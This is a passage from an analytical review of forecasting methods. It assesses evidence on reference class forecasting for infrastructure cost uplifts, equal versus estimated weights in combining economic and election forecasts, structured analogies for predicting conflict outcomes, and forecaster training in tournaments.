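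The 2020 uplifts also cover earlier planning stages. For an 80% chance of staying within budget, the rail uplift is 60% at final approval but 121% at the first formal stage. Applying the 121% uplift to the Edinburgh tram would have given £564 million, much closer to the final cost, but using a 2020 figure for a 2004 forecast would be leakage. The uplift is 61 percentage points higher at the first stage for all of rail, roads, bridges and tunnels, buildings, IT systems and rolling stock. This suggests that the consultants estimated a single stage effect from a broad pool and added it to every class. If so, the uplifts combine a narrow class for project type with a broad one for stage, which is a reasonable way to use scarce data.

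### Grouping transit lines by physical features

Labels such as "light rail" and "metro" are administrative, and two lines with the same label can be very different to build. A blog post from May 2026, *Reference Class Forecasting Depends on How You Define “Similar”*, describes a study that regrouped US transit projects by track length, number of stations, share of the route underground and rolling stock. An algorithm formed the groups from these features without using cost or schedule outcomes. This protects against one kind of hindsight, in which someone draws the boundaries around projects already known to have gone badly.

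The new groups had different distributions of overruns and therefore different uplifts. The post does not report how large the changes were. It sensibly recommends that forecasters explain how they formed their classes and test alternatives. But almost any regrouping of a small set of projects, even a random one, will change the uplifts. The result would be better evidence about similarity if the changes were larger than those from random groups of the same sizes, and better still if the new groups gave more accurate forecasts for projects left out of them.

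### Budgets before and after the uplifts

Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, argues that backtests on finished projects have limited value for testing this method, because the planners of those projects did not know that anyone would correct their estimates. Planners who expect an uplift may lower their estimates to compensate, and people may spend more because the budget is larger. Either reaction would make past overruns a worse guide to future ones. Park therefore looked at what happened after the UK made the method compulsory.

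Park compared 39 large UK transport projects, approved after 2003 and finished before 2019, with 50 large public projects from an older Treasury review. The average overrun was 38% in the older group and 5% in the newer one. But the two groups are different classes. The older review covered public procurement in general, while 35 of the 39 newer projects were roads, which usually overrun less.

A rough calculation accounts for most of the rest. UK roads in the 2020 data cost on average 20% more than estimates that left out contingency, whereas Park measured overruns against budgets that included it. If a road costs 1.20 times its estimate and its budget is 1.15 times the estimate, the overrun is 1.20/1.15 − 1, or about 4%, close to the 4.7% average for Park's UK roads. The uplift could therefore have produced nearly all the improvement without any change in how well people estimated or built.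 This is a real benefit, since the aim was more realistic budgets, but adding an arbitrary 15% to every road's estimate would have worked equally well.

The share of projects within budget is a better check on calibration. The department aimed for 50%, and 24 of the 39 projects (62%) came in within budget. Park presents the extra 12 points as a success, though a calibrated forecaster would aim to be close to 50%. If the true chance was 50%, a share this high or higher would occur about one time in ten, so the budgets may have been about right. The uplift corrected the average, but individual projects still ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over.

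Park also compared the UK projects with 68 US projects whose planners had used simulations instead of reference classes. The US planners aimed for a 70% chance of staying within budget, but only 53% of their projects did. This is fairly good evidence that the US budgets were too low. It is weaker evidence that reference classes explain the difference between the countries, which differ in many other ways. When Park applied the 70% standard to both countries and looked only at roads, the difference in average overrun was no longer statistically significant at the usual level (p = 0.085). Both samples also leave out cancelled projects and cost increases before the design was complete.

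Better estimates can have other causes too. The Federal Transit Administration, which helps fund US transit lines, credits project oversight with improving cost estimates in *Predicted vs Actual Impacts of CIG Projects 2020* (2021). If oversight also tightened in the UK after 2003, any resulting improvement would appear in Park's figures as a benefit of the uplifts.

Larger budgets can also stop good projects. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 papers, discusses a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. Uplifts would have stopped some dams that lost money, but also some that were worth building. A single uplift for all dams does not separate the two kinds, which is the practical drawback of a forecast without much sharpness.

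### Tests on ordinary projects

Most construction is much smaller than this. Consultants for the UK government examined 5,294 projects by Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railways, and found a median size of £650,000. Most were maintenance or improvements. The consultants kept them out of the class for new railways and proposed a boundary of £7 million, so the uplifts in the table above are not a guide to ordinary work.

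*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared the method with two common alternatives, Monte Carlo simulation and earned value management. In Monte Carlo simulation, a planner gives each activity a range of possible costs or durations, and a computer draws from those ranges many times to produce a distribution for the whole project. Earned value management extrapolates from progress once work has begun. If a project with a budget of £10 million has spent £5 million on work budgeted at £4 million, the simplest version assumes the same ratio for the remaining work and forecasts a total of £12.5 million.

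Cantarelli and colleagues describe a comparison of forecasting methods that used data from one construction project and four reference classes, from construction projects in general down to the finishing of offices. The criteria were accuracy, stability and how early the forecasts became useful. Reference class forecasting did best for both cost and time, but only when the projects in the class were similar enough to the one being forecast.

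This is one of the few direct comparisons of narrow and broad classes in construction, and it favours narrow ones. But it covers a single project, so the most accurate class is whichever happened to have errors like that project's. The highest uplift was the most accurate in Edinburgh for the same reason. The same researchers later used 23 finished projects in *Improving project forecast accuracy by integrating earned value management with exponential smoothing* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2017), but that study combined several methods, so it is hard to treat it as a larger version of the first test.

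*Efficacy of Estimation Methods in Forecasting Building Projects' Costs* (Bayram and Al-Jibouri, 2016) has a much better design. It fitted models to 316 of 420 public buildings in Turkey and tested them on the other 104. It compared reference class forecasting with regression, two kinds of neural network and another statistical model, using four measures of error. According to Cantarelli and colleagues, reference class forecasting did best when the starting point was a crude estimate from floor area, made before design, but regression and one of the neural networks did better once a detailed estimate existed. Reference class forecasting therefore seems to help most when little is known about the building. However, the buildings were all of one broad kind, and the test did not compare narrow classes with broad ones.

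Results elsewhere are mixed. Cantarelli and colleagues report that the method worked for large, similar chemical projects but not for a varied set of smaller ones. A study of 110 transport projects in Iceland found no clear reason to adopt it, perhaps because the road agency's estimates were already fairly accurate, leaving little bias for an uplift to correct.

### Fifty-two projects and six properties

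The most detailed evidence on how narrow a class should be comes from Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam, in the 2020 conference paper *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*. They asked 76 project managers in Belgium and Italy which properties, such as industry, size or country, best identify similar projects. They then tested the six best properties, alone and in combination, on 52 projects supplied by the managers. For each project, they corrected the original forecast using the forecast errors of the other projects in its class. The table shows the average gain in accuracy, in percentage points.

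| Properties used | Gain for duration | Gain for cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 2.45 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 3.56 | 2.65 |
| 4 | 4.12 | 3.52 |
| 5 | 6.89 | 3.82 |
| 6 | 6.56 | 3.15 |

Servranckx and colleagues concluded that narrower classes generally produce better forecasts, up to an optimal number of properties. They also tried an uplift that accounted for the variance of past errors, but it made the forecasts worse however many properties they used, by an average of 6.36 points for duration. They suggest that the uplift overcorrected, replacing optimistic forecasts with pessimistic ones.

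The data set has too few projects to divide by all five properties. If each property has only two levels, such as large and small, there are 32 classes, and 52 projects would average 1.6 per class. With three levels, as in the diagram that Servranckx and colleagues use to explain the method, there are 243 classes, almost five for every project. Real projects cluster, so some classes would hold several projects and many would be empty. With the UK consultants' minimum of 20 projects per class, the whole data set could support two classes.

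Such small classes can still win, but the properties have to be very informative. Suppose the forecaster uses the average overrun in the class as the uplift. If the class has $n$ projects and overruns within it have variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error for a new project is

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

The 1 accounts for how far the new project itself falls from the class average, and the $1/n$ for the error in estimating that average from few projects. A broad class of all 51 other projects has a factor of 1.02, while a class of two has a factor of 1.5. The class of two therefore does better only if its variance is at least 32% smaller than the broad class's. For a class of 20, a variance 3% smaller is enough.

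The managers' properties may really explain a third of the variation in overruns, but 52 projects is a small sample for establishing that, and the managers already knew how their own projects had turned out when they ranked the properties. The evidence that adding the sixth property did harm is even weaker. Duration accuracy fell by only 0.33 points, and if each row averages every combination of properties, the five-property row averages six combinations while the six-property row comes from just one.

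In the journal version, *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations*, Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021) again found that accuracy rose with the number of properties, but they were more cautious, warning that smaller classes made the results less reliable. They also used cross-validation, setting aside part of the data, building the classes from the rest, scoring the forecasts for the part set aside, and then repeating with a different part. This keeps a project's own overrun out of its forecast, but it does not add any projects. Unless researchers also sort the projects by date, a forecast can use projects that finished after the one being forecast had begun.

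### Weighting projects instead of dividing them

Matching on five properties excludes any project that differs on one of them. Similarity weights keep those projects but give them less influence. Suppose a forecaster keeps all 52 projects, giving the two closest a weight of 10 each and the other 50 a weight of 1 each. The two closest then supply 29% of the total weight. If overruns are equally variable, the weighted average is about as precise as an unweighted average of about 20 projects ($(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2 = 70^2/250$). This meets the UK consultants' minimum while still favouring the closest matches, but it does not show that 10 is the right weight.

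Cantarelli and colleagues describe one such scheme, Zani and Adey's weighted reference class forecasting. A first empirical study found that it gave more certain and more conservative estimates, but Cantarelli and colleagues advise caution because hardly anyone has tested it since. More conservative estimates will look better on any set of projects that ran over budget, whatever the weights. It would be more useful to compare the scheme with an equally weighted class that has the same average uplift, because the weighted scheme could then do better only by identifying which projects would overrun most.

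## Equal and estimated weights in economic and election forecasts

Economists and election forecasters have directly tested equal weights against estimated ones, since growth figures appear every quarter and elections happen regularly. But they average forecasts from experts, statistical models or polls, rather than base rates from reference classes.

A base rate is also a forecast with an error, so the same arithmetic applies. But estimated weights need a record of past errors. An economist who has answered forty quarterly surveys has such a record, while the class of horses one win from the Triple Crown since 1950 gains at most one new case a year. Estimating weights for reference classes therefore requires keeping a record for kinds of class, such as "companies in the same industry", and assuming that a kind that did well on earlier questions will do well on the next. For averaging to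 help, the classes also need to make different errors. Two economists with different data may err in opposite directions, so averaging cancels part of the error, but nested classes share many cases and tend to err in the same direction.

### The forecast combination puzzle

In 1969 Bates and Granger proposed weighting forecasts according to their past errors. The best possible weights can't do worse than equal ones, because equal weights are among the options. Yet when economists estimated the best weights from data, equal weights often did better. Stock and Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004, according to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015). They had compared many weighting schemes, and *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports that the best schemes often adapted little or not at all to the data.

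Recent work still treats the plain average as the method to beat. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), a compendium, quotes the conclusion that there is "only a very modest case" for anything but equal weights. *Bayesian Forecast Combination with Predictive Priors via Particle Filtering* (2025) uses equal weights as a benchmark for a new, much more elaborate scheme.

*Quantitative Methods in Finance* cites a 1978 finding that most of the improvement from averaging comes from the first two or three forecasts. If every forecast has an error variance of 1 and every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the average of two forecasts has an error variance of 0.75 and the average of three has 0.67. Adding more forecasts can't reduce the variance below 0.5.

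### The best weights for two forecasts

Take two forecasts whose errors average zero, with variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ and correlation $\rho$. If the first gets weight $w$ and the second $1-w$, the variance of the combined error is

$$V(w) = w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2.$$

This is a parabola in $w$. Its lowest point is at

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - \rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{D}, \qquad D = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2,$$

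where $D$ is the variance of the difference between the two errors. The first equation then becomes

$$V(w) = V(w^*) + D\,(w - w^*)^2.$$

A slightly wrong weight therefore adds very little to the combined forecast's error. If the two forecasts have equally large errors, $w^*$ is exactly one half, whatever their correlation.

Suppose the error variances are 1 and 1.2 and the covariance $\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2$ is 0.6. Then $D$ is 1 and the best weight on the first forecast is 0.6. The best weights give a variance of 0.84, and equal weights give 0.85. Even someone who knew the variances and covariance exactly would reduce the variance by only just over 1% compared with the plain average.

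### What it costs to estimate them

Nobody knows the variances and the correlation, so the forecaster estimates $w^*$ from $T$ past pairs of errors. If the errors are independent over time and their pattern doesn't change, the variance of the estimate is about $V(w^*)/(TD)$. Putting this in place of $(w-w^*)^2$ cancels $D$, and the expected cost of estimation is about

$$\frac{V(w^*)}{T}.$$

With 20 past cases, the standard error of the estimated weight in the example is about 0.2, so the forecaster could easily arrive at 0.4 or 0.8 instead of 0.6. The expected loss from this error is 0.042, four times the 0.01 that better weights could gain. With 200 cases, the loss falls to about 0.004, less than the possible gain, so estimating the weight is worthwhile. The loss and the gain are equal at 84 cases, or 21 years of quarterly data.

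The second row of the table changes one number, raising the variance of the weaker forecast from 1.2 to 3.

| Variances of the two errors | Equal weights | Best weights | Estimated from 20 cases | Estimated from 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.2 | 0.850 | 0.840 | 0.882 | 0.844 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.300 | 0.943 | 0.990 | 0.948 |

When one forecast is much worse than the other, even 20 cases are plenty for estimating the weights. The plain average does worse than the better forecast alone because it gives half the weight to the bad one.

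Combining more forecasts means estimating more weights. With $K$ forecasts and $T$ observations, estimating the weights increases the error variance by a fraction of roughly $(K-1)/T$, or about 10% for five forecasts and 40 quarters of data.

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attributed the puzzle to this kind of estimation error and supported the explanation with simulations. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, then worked out the theory, treating the weights as uncertain from the start. They also pointed out that forecasters usually estimate the weights from the same data as the forecasts, so the two can be correlated and the combination can be biased even if each forecast is unbiased.

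In their simulation, which follows a design by Smith and Wallis, they generated an artificial series in which each value depends on the previous two. They made two forecasts of its last value, one from the value just before it and one from the value before that. They estimated the weights from 30 earlier values and repeated this a million times in each setting. When the two forecasts had similar errors, the estimated best weights usually raised the error variance by 3–4% compared with equal weights, close to the 1/30 that the formula predicts. When the errors were very unequal, the estimated weights lowered the variance by up to about 15%.

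In the setting with that largest gain, the variances of the two forecasts come to 5.26 and 2.32. Equal weights gave 2.71 and estimated weights gave 2.28. Most of the improvement therefore came from ignoring the worse forecast, which a forecaster could have done without calculating any weights.

### Leaving out the correlation

Smith and Wallis recommend a simpler estimated weight, which ignores the correlation and is inversely proportional to the forecast's error variance. For two forecasts, the weight on the first is $\sigma_2^2/(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)$. In the example with variances of 1 and 1.2, this is 0.55 instead of 0.6. This weight achieves about 70% of the possible gain if the variances are known, and its estimate varies less than half as much from sample to sample.

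The results of Claeskens and colleagues also favor the simpler weights. In one set of 13 settings, most with forecasts of unequal quality, the full formula clearly beat equal weights in only five. The simpler weights beat equal weights in ten and were less than half a percent worse in the other three.

The full formula also produces a negative weight when the correlation is higher than the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger one. If the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, this happens at any correlation above 0.67. Nested reference classes have high correlations, and a negative weight would mean that a higher base rate in one class lowers the forecast, which is a strange conclusion to accept from 20 cases.

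### Yes-or-no questions need longer records

Weights for base rates are much harder to estimate than weights for economic forecasts, because economic data show how far a forecast missed, while a yes-or-no question shows only whether the event happened. A forecaster who said 30% learns very little from the outcome about whether the right answer was 20% or 40%.

Suppose two reference classes typically miss an event's true chance by 10 and 15 percentage points, and their misses are independent. The best weight on the first class is 0.69, but equal weights raise the expected Brier score by only 0.0012 over the best weights. If forecasters could see the true chances afterwards, estimated weights would need fewer than ten past questions to do as well as equal weights.

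But the forecaster sees only outcomes, so the $q(1-q)$ term of the Brier score, where $q$ is now each event's true chance, also adds noise to the estimate. If that term averages 0.17, estimating the weights adds about $0.177/T$ to the expected Brier score, and estimated weights match equal weights only after about 147 independent questions. The economic and election results below mostly concern growth rates and vote shares, so they probably make estimated weights look easier to use than they would be for reference classes on yes-or-no questions.

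### The European Central Bank's forecasters

The European Central Bank (ECB) surveys professional forecasters every quarter about growth, unemployment and inflation in the euro area. In *Combining expert forecasts*, Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013) used this survey to test whether other ways of combining forecasts could beat the plain average. They tried averages that left out extreme forecasts, weights based on past performance, estimates of the best weights, combinations built on the main patterns that the forecasts share, and Bayesian shrinkage, which pulls estimated weights toward a fixed starting point. To imitate real forecasting, they scored each method on data they had not used to set its weights.

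For growth and unemployment, few schemes did better than the plain average. The evidence for improvement was stronger for inflation. But Genre and colleagues had tried many schemes. If 20 schemes are no better than the plain average, and each has an independent 5% chance of appearing significantly better, the chance that at least one does is 64%. (Schemes that combine the same forecasts are not independent, so the real chance is lower.)

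They therefore applied White's reality check, which tests whether the best result is better than luck would produce across all the schemes tried. Given the result, they warned against assuming that the improvements would last. This is good evidence that the plain average is hard to beat, but not that it is the best method, because a true advantage of one or two percent would be almost impossible to detect in a decade or so of quarterly data.

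### Bayesian weights for insurgencies and court votes

Bayesian model averaging gives each model a weight proportional to the probability that it assigned to the outcomes already seen. Small advantages compound quickly, so a model that gives each outcome 10% more probability than its rival is ahead by 117 to 1 after 50 outcomes and gets 99% of the weight.

In 2012, Montgomery, Hollenbach and Ward tested a less extreme version in *Improving Predictions Using Ensemble Bayesian Model Averaging*. Their ensemble method treats each outcome as coming from a mixture of the models' forecast distributions. It gives more weight to models that were accurate in the past, especially when the other models did not make the same correct forecasts.

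Montgomery and colleagues tested estimated weights on forecasts of insurgencies in 29 countries in Asia and the Pacific. They fitted three models to data up to 2007, set the weights on data from 2008 and 2009, and scored the forecasts for each month of 2010. The weighted ensemble had a Brier score of 0.04, against 0.052 for the plain average and 0.06 for the best single model. Estimated weights clearly did better, helped by 696 country-months of data for only three models.

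The comparison favored the ensemble, though. Montgomery and colleagues deliberately included a crude model whose Brier score of 0.09 was about what a forecaster would get by always predicting the overall frequency of insurgencies. The ensemble gave this model no weight, while the plain average gave it a third. The ensemble method also recalibrates each model's probabilities before combining them. If the plain average used the original probabilities, some of its disadvantage came from the lack of recalibration rather than from equal weights.

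Another test combined a statistical model with expert predictions of votes by US Supreme Court justices. The estimated weights were 0.32 for the model and 0.68 for the experts. The ensemble's Brier score was 0.18, against 0.29 for the model alone and 0.23 for the experts alone. Montgomery and colleagues don't report an equal average for these votes, but the two separate scores imply that, before any recalibration, it would have scored within about 0.01 of the weighted average, whatever the correlation between the errors. Combining the forecasts probably mattered far more than the choice of weights.

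### Six election models

Montgomery and colleagues also forecast nine US presidential elections, from 1976 to 2008, with six published models of the incumbent party's share of the two-party vote. For each election, they fitted the models to earlier elections and set the weights using results since 1952, so they had six elections from which to set the six weights for 1976.

Over the nine elections, the ensemble missed by an average of 1.5 percentage points and the best single model by 1.8. The paper does not report a plain average, but it gives the individual errors for 2004 and 2008, so one is easy to calculate for those years.

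| Model | Weight, 2004 | Error, 2004 | Weight, 2008 | Error, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell | 0.40 | +0.5 | 0.36 | +6.3 |
| Abramowitz | 0.00 | +2.2 | 0.06 | −2.4 |
| Hibbs | 0.12 | +1.5 | 0.25 | −1.4 |
| Fair | 0.48 | +4.8 | 0.00 | −2.0 |
| Lewis-Beck and Tien | 0.00 | −0.4 | 0.17 | −2.6 |
| Erikson and Wlezien | 0.00 | +4.8 | 0.17 | −0.1 |
| Ensemble | | +2.1 | | −0.5 |
| Plain average | | +2.2 | | −0.4 |

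The ensemble and the plain average both missed by an average of 1.3 points. (The ensemble's forecasts are apparently not simple weighted means, which would have missed by 2.7 and 1.3 points with these weights.)

Two elections can't settle which method is better. Fair's model had the largest estimated weight before the 2004 election and none four years later, after one large error. Abramowitz's model had the smallest past errors in both years but received almost no weight, because its forecasts closely resembled those of other models. Each of these weights may be justified, but 14 past elections are too few for a forecaster to rule out noise.

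In *Limitations of Ensemble Bayesian Model Averaging for forecasting social science problems*, Graefe, Küchenhoff and colleagues (2015) compared ensemble Bayesian model averaging with a plain average of the forecasts. They reanalysed and extended a published study of US presidential elections and found that the ensemble method's error was 33% higher than the plain average's. They also reviewed five earlier studies of economic forecasts. The plain average was more accurate in four of them, and the ensemble method's error was 5% higher on average. The difference is much larger for elections, but that result rests on far fewer outcomes.

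Graefe also works on PollyVote, a project that forecasts US elections with equal weights, so he was not a neutral judge. But Montgomery and colleagues partly conceded the point in *Calibrating ensemble forecasting models with sparse data in the social sciences* (2015), where they write that the standard ensemble method performs well with many observations, fairly few models and little missing data, and that social science data generally don't meet these requirements.

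### Equal weights among groups

PollyVote gives equal weight to each kind of forecasting method, so individual forecasts can have unequal weights. *The PollyVote forecast for the 2016 American presidential election* (2016) describes the procedure, which sorts forecasts into six kinds of method, averages within each kind, and then averages the six results. If one kind contains 20 models and another contains two, each of the two counts ten times as much as each of the 20.

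Averaging near-duplicates first is sensible, and it could work for reference classes too. A forecaster with five overlapping classes of technology companies and one class of government projects could average the five first, so that together they don't outweigh the sixth. But someone still has to decide how to group the classes, and different groupings give different forecasts.

*The PollyVote forecast for the 2024 US presidential election* reports that the combined forecast was more accurate than any of its components over the five elections from 2004 to 2020. The combined forecast missed the popular vote by an average of 0.8 points during the last 100 days of each campaign. That is an impressive record for averaging, but it does not show whether equal weights are more accurate than estimated ones.

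### When estimated weights do better

The derivation suggests that estimated weights should do better when the record is long, the forecasts are few and their errors are very unequal. The insurgency test met all three conditions. But a record is useful only while the pattern of errors stays the same. A forecaster who worries that the pattern will change can use only recent data. *Bayesian Forecast Combination with Predictive Priors via Particle Filtering* does this in one version of its Bayesian weights, which uses only the previous 24 months. With two forecasts, estimating weights from a record that short would add about 4% to the error variance.

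Reference classes may vary more in quality than professional forecasters do. Economists who answer the same survey read the same statistics and know one another's forecasts, so their errors are likely to be similar in size. Nothing keeps reference classes similar in this way, and a careless forecaster can easily include one that is almost irrelevant. The success of equal weights among economists therefore supports equal weights for classes that have already passed some test of relevance, but it is weaker evidence for weighting every conceivable class equally.

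A compromise is to estimate the weights and then pull them part of the way toward equality. If $\hat w$ is the estimated weight on the first of two forecasts, the forecaster uses

$$w = \lambda \hat w + (1-\lambda)\tfrac{1}{2},$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 (equal weights) and 1 (fully estimated weights). In the earlier example with similar forecasts and 20 past cases, going halfway gives an expected error variance of 0.853, almost as good as the 0.850 from equal weights. With very unequal forecasts it gives 1.044, much better than the 1.300 from equal weights and not far from the 0.990 from fully estimated ones. For a forecaster who doesn't know which situation applies, halfway is a good choice.

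Restricting the weights has a similar effect. In *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts*, Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone estimated the best weights for the ECB survey but required them to be positive and sum to one. They found this workable even with many forecasts, because the restriction keeps the weights from becoming extreme.

In theory, the best value of $\lambda$ is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{(w^*-\frac{1}{2})^2}{(w^*-\frac{1}{2})^2 + \mathrm{var}(\hat w)}.$$

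With 20 cases this is 0.19 for the similar forecasts and 0.88 for the unequal ones. But the formula contains $w^*$, which the forecaster doesn't know. Searching for the best $\lambda$ in the same 20 cases only adds another number to estimate, so it is usually safer to fix $\lambda$ in advance or take it from a longer record of similar questions.

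## Conflicts and geopolitical questions

Election forecasters predict the same quantity every few years, but someone forecasting whether a country will bomb its neighbour's dam has only a few earlier disputes that partly resemble the current one. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested whether experts predict such decisions better when they work through similar cases step by step. Their 2004 working paper of the same title reports the same main results and describes the design in detail.

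### From analogies to a forecast

Each expert read up to two pages describing a real conflict, with a list of three to six possible outcomes. The experts in the analogies group then described as many similar conflicts as they could, noted similarities and differences, and rated each case's similarity from 0 to 10. They also marked which listed outcome was closest to how each case had ended. An administrator then turned these answers into a forecast.

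The administrator took the outcome of the highest-rated analogy and ignored the rest. If two analogies tied, the administrator chose the outcome with more support from the expert's answers.

One expert considered a hostile bid for a telecommunications company and listed three analogies. A bank takeover, rated 8 for similarity, pointed to a sale at about the price offered. A merger of government agencies, rated 4, pointed to a sale at a much higher price. A merger of two facilities, rated 3, pointed to a sale of the mobile business alone. Under the rule, the forecast was therefore a sale at about the price offered. Similarity weights would instead have given that outcome a probability of 8/15, or 53%, and the other two 27% and 20%.

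The experts gave numerical ratings, but the rule used only the order of the ratings. The rule works like the one-class scheme with a class of one case.

### Eight conflicts

Unaided experts picked the right outcome 32% of the time, little better than the 28% expected from guessing. Experts using structured analogies were right 46% of the time. The table gives the results for each conflict, with the number of forecasts in brackets.

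| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided experts | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of a telecommunications company | 25% | 0% (8) | 8% (12) |
| Artists' occupation of a gallery | 17% | 10% (20) | 27% (11) |
| Athletes' demand for 55% of revenue | 25% | 18% (11) | 57% (14) |
| Employee's complaint about a downgraded job | 25% | 31% (13) | 36% (14) |
| Manufacturer's investment in new plants | 33% | 36% (14) | 38% (8) |
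| Appliance maker's offer to a supermarket chain | 33% | 38% (17) | 50% (12) |
| Water dispute between two countries | 33% | 50% (8) | 92% (12) |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33% | 73% (15) | 57% (14) |
| Average | 28% | 32% (106) | 46% (97) |

The 203 forecasts came from 66 experts and concern only eight outcomes, so most experts must have answered about several conflicts. Green and Armstrong sensibly based their significance test on the eight differences between the two methods instead of the individual forecasts. If analogies made no difference, each difference would be equally likely to have the opposite sign. Of the 256 possible combinations of signs, 11 give an average gain at least as large as the observed one, which is a p-value of 0.04.

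That test is one-sided. A two-sided test doubles the p-value to about 0.09. From the same eight differences, the 95% confidence interval for the average gain is about −2 to 30 percentage points. About three-quarters of the net gain comes from the water dispute and the athletes' pay. The evidence favours structured analogies, but it is compatible with almost no benefit or a very large one.

### Experts who could not think of an analogy

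Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two methods at random. They considered this unnecessary because they wanted experts, not a representative sample. But the purpose of random assignment is to make the two groups alike.

Of the 106 unaided forecasts, 44 came from experts who had received the analogies questionnaire but couldn't think of any analogies. For the water dispute and the telecommunications takeover, all the unaided forecasts came from such experts. In those two conflicts, the table compares people who could recall a similar case with people who could not, and the first group may have known more about such disputes. Analogies also seem to have helped most in the water dispute.

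It is fairer to compare experts by what Green and Armstrong asked them to do. For the six conflicts that had both kinds of expert, the published percentages imply an average accuracy of about 43% among experts asked for analogies (including those who thought of none) and 32% among those asked only for a forecast. The remaining gain of 11 points is a good sign for the method, but some of it may reflect who replied, because the analogies questionnaire took more work and fewer people returned it.

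### The 60% figure

The most impressive result is 60% accuracy among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Green and Armstrong also counted the experience of close relatives, such as a wife or brother-in-law. The result comes from only 23 forecasts across eight conflicts, about three each. Each conflict counts equally in the average, so for a conflict with three forecasts, changing one from right to wrong would lower the result by about four points.

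The other 72 forecasts in this comparison were 39% accurate. The experts who thought of several analogies may have been better informed to begin with, so making an expert add a second, weaker analogy might not help.

By other measures, more experienced experts did worse. Experts with at least five years in conflict management improved on guessing slightly less than those with fewer years, and experts who claimed more experience of similar conflicts did worse than those who claimed less. Green and Armstrong had expected direct knowledge of the analogy to help, so they did not simply pick the best of many ways to split the data. Even so, the 60% accuracy is promising but needs testing on new experts before anyone relies on it.

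### Other ways to count the analogies

After testing their own rule, Green and Armstrong tried four others on the 210 analogies that had both a similarity rating and an outcome. Choosing the outcome with the most analogies, which is a form of equal weighting, gave 40% accuracy. Choosing the outcome with the highest total similarity rating gave 39%. The last two rules divided each expert's analogies among the outcomes in proportion to either the total ratings, which gave 40%, or the average ratings, which gave 39%.

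This tests the weights directly, since the cases stay the same and only their weighting changes. Similarity weights did no better than equal weights. Using only the closest case did better than either, at 46%.

Green and Armstrong chose the closest-case rule before they saw its accuracy, so they did not select it for scoring best. But 53 of the 97 forecasts came from experts with only one analogy, for whom all the rules should give the same forecast, so the six-point difference depends mostly on the other 44. The scores are also not strictly comparable, because an expert with three analogies counted as three forecasts under the alternative schemes and as one under the original rule. With only eight outcomes, this is weak evidence for discarding every case except the closest.

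After listing and rating their analogies, the experts also made their own forecasts, which were 42% accurate, slightly worse than the rule. In the 22 cases where experts contradicted their own analogies, they were right 25% of the time, while the rule would have been right 45% of the time. Letting experts override the analogies did not help here, even though they knew details about the conflict that the rule ignored.

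### Recognised conflicts and requests for frequencies

All but one of the conflict descriptions drew on media reports or experts' accounts, so some participants might have known how a conflict ended. Green and Armstrong disguised past conflicts where they thought it necessary, and asked the experts whether they recognised them. They removed the answers in the eight cases where an expert correctly identified the conflict.

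This removes the most obvious form of leakage, but it doesn't exclude an expert who half remembers a similar news story without connecting it to the description. The instructions also did not restrict the analogies to earlier events. The manufacturer's investment decision dates from 1975, and an expert answering in 2003 could compare it with a decision from the 1990s. A backtest with a forecast date of 1975 would have to exclude that analogy.

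Listing cases takes time (a median of 30 minutes for experts who worked alone), so a forecaster might prefer to ask for a frequency directly. The companion study *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* tried this on eight conflicts. Novices imagined 100 similar situations and estimated how many would end in each way, which produced 89 sets of frequencies. Forecasts based on these frequencies were no more accurate, a disappointing result quoted in the blog post *Elusive Conflict Experts*. The novices could imagine 100 similar situations without remembering any real ones, so their frequencies may have been ordinary guesses in another form.

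### Training in forecasting tournaments

Tournaments provide many more outcomes. Starting in 2010, the US intelligence community's research agency ran contests with hundreds of questions about elections, wars, epidemics and markets. The Good Judgment Project competed in the earliest contest, recruiting thousands of forecasters and training some of them. In the final version of the training, the first item on the checklist was to look for comparison classes, another name for reference classes.

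*Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2016 study by Chang and co-authors, which found that this training improved accuracy and that forecasters who more often reported using comparison classes did better. The effect of training was tested experimentally, but the link with comparison classes is only a correlation. It also relies on forecasters ticking a box afterwards to report their method, and people's memories of how they reached a judgement are often unreliable.

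Karvetski and colleagues used four years of the project's data to estimate the effect of training. They standardised each person's score on each question, so that 1 means one standard deviation better than the average forecaster. Training improved scores by 0.09, and working in a team improved them by 0.18. Among people who worked alone, the difference between trained and untrained forecasters was 0.19 in the first year, 0.25 in the second, 0.04 in the third and 0.08 in the fourth.

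The project assigned people to training at random, but this analysis includes only forecasters who made at least ten predictions in a year and wrote reasons of at least ten words. Of the 2,400 people who began the first year, 69 qualified, and 23 of those worked alone. Trained forecasters wrote about 16 more words per forecast, so training could affect who qualified. This makes the estimates less reliable than those from an experiment that keeps everyone it assigned.

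The training also taught other skills, such as averaging predictions from different sources and avoiding overconfidence, so even a perfect experiment on the whole course could not show how much of the gain came from reference classes.

### Base rates in written reasons

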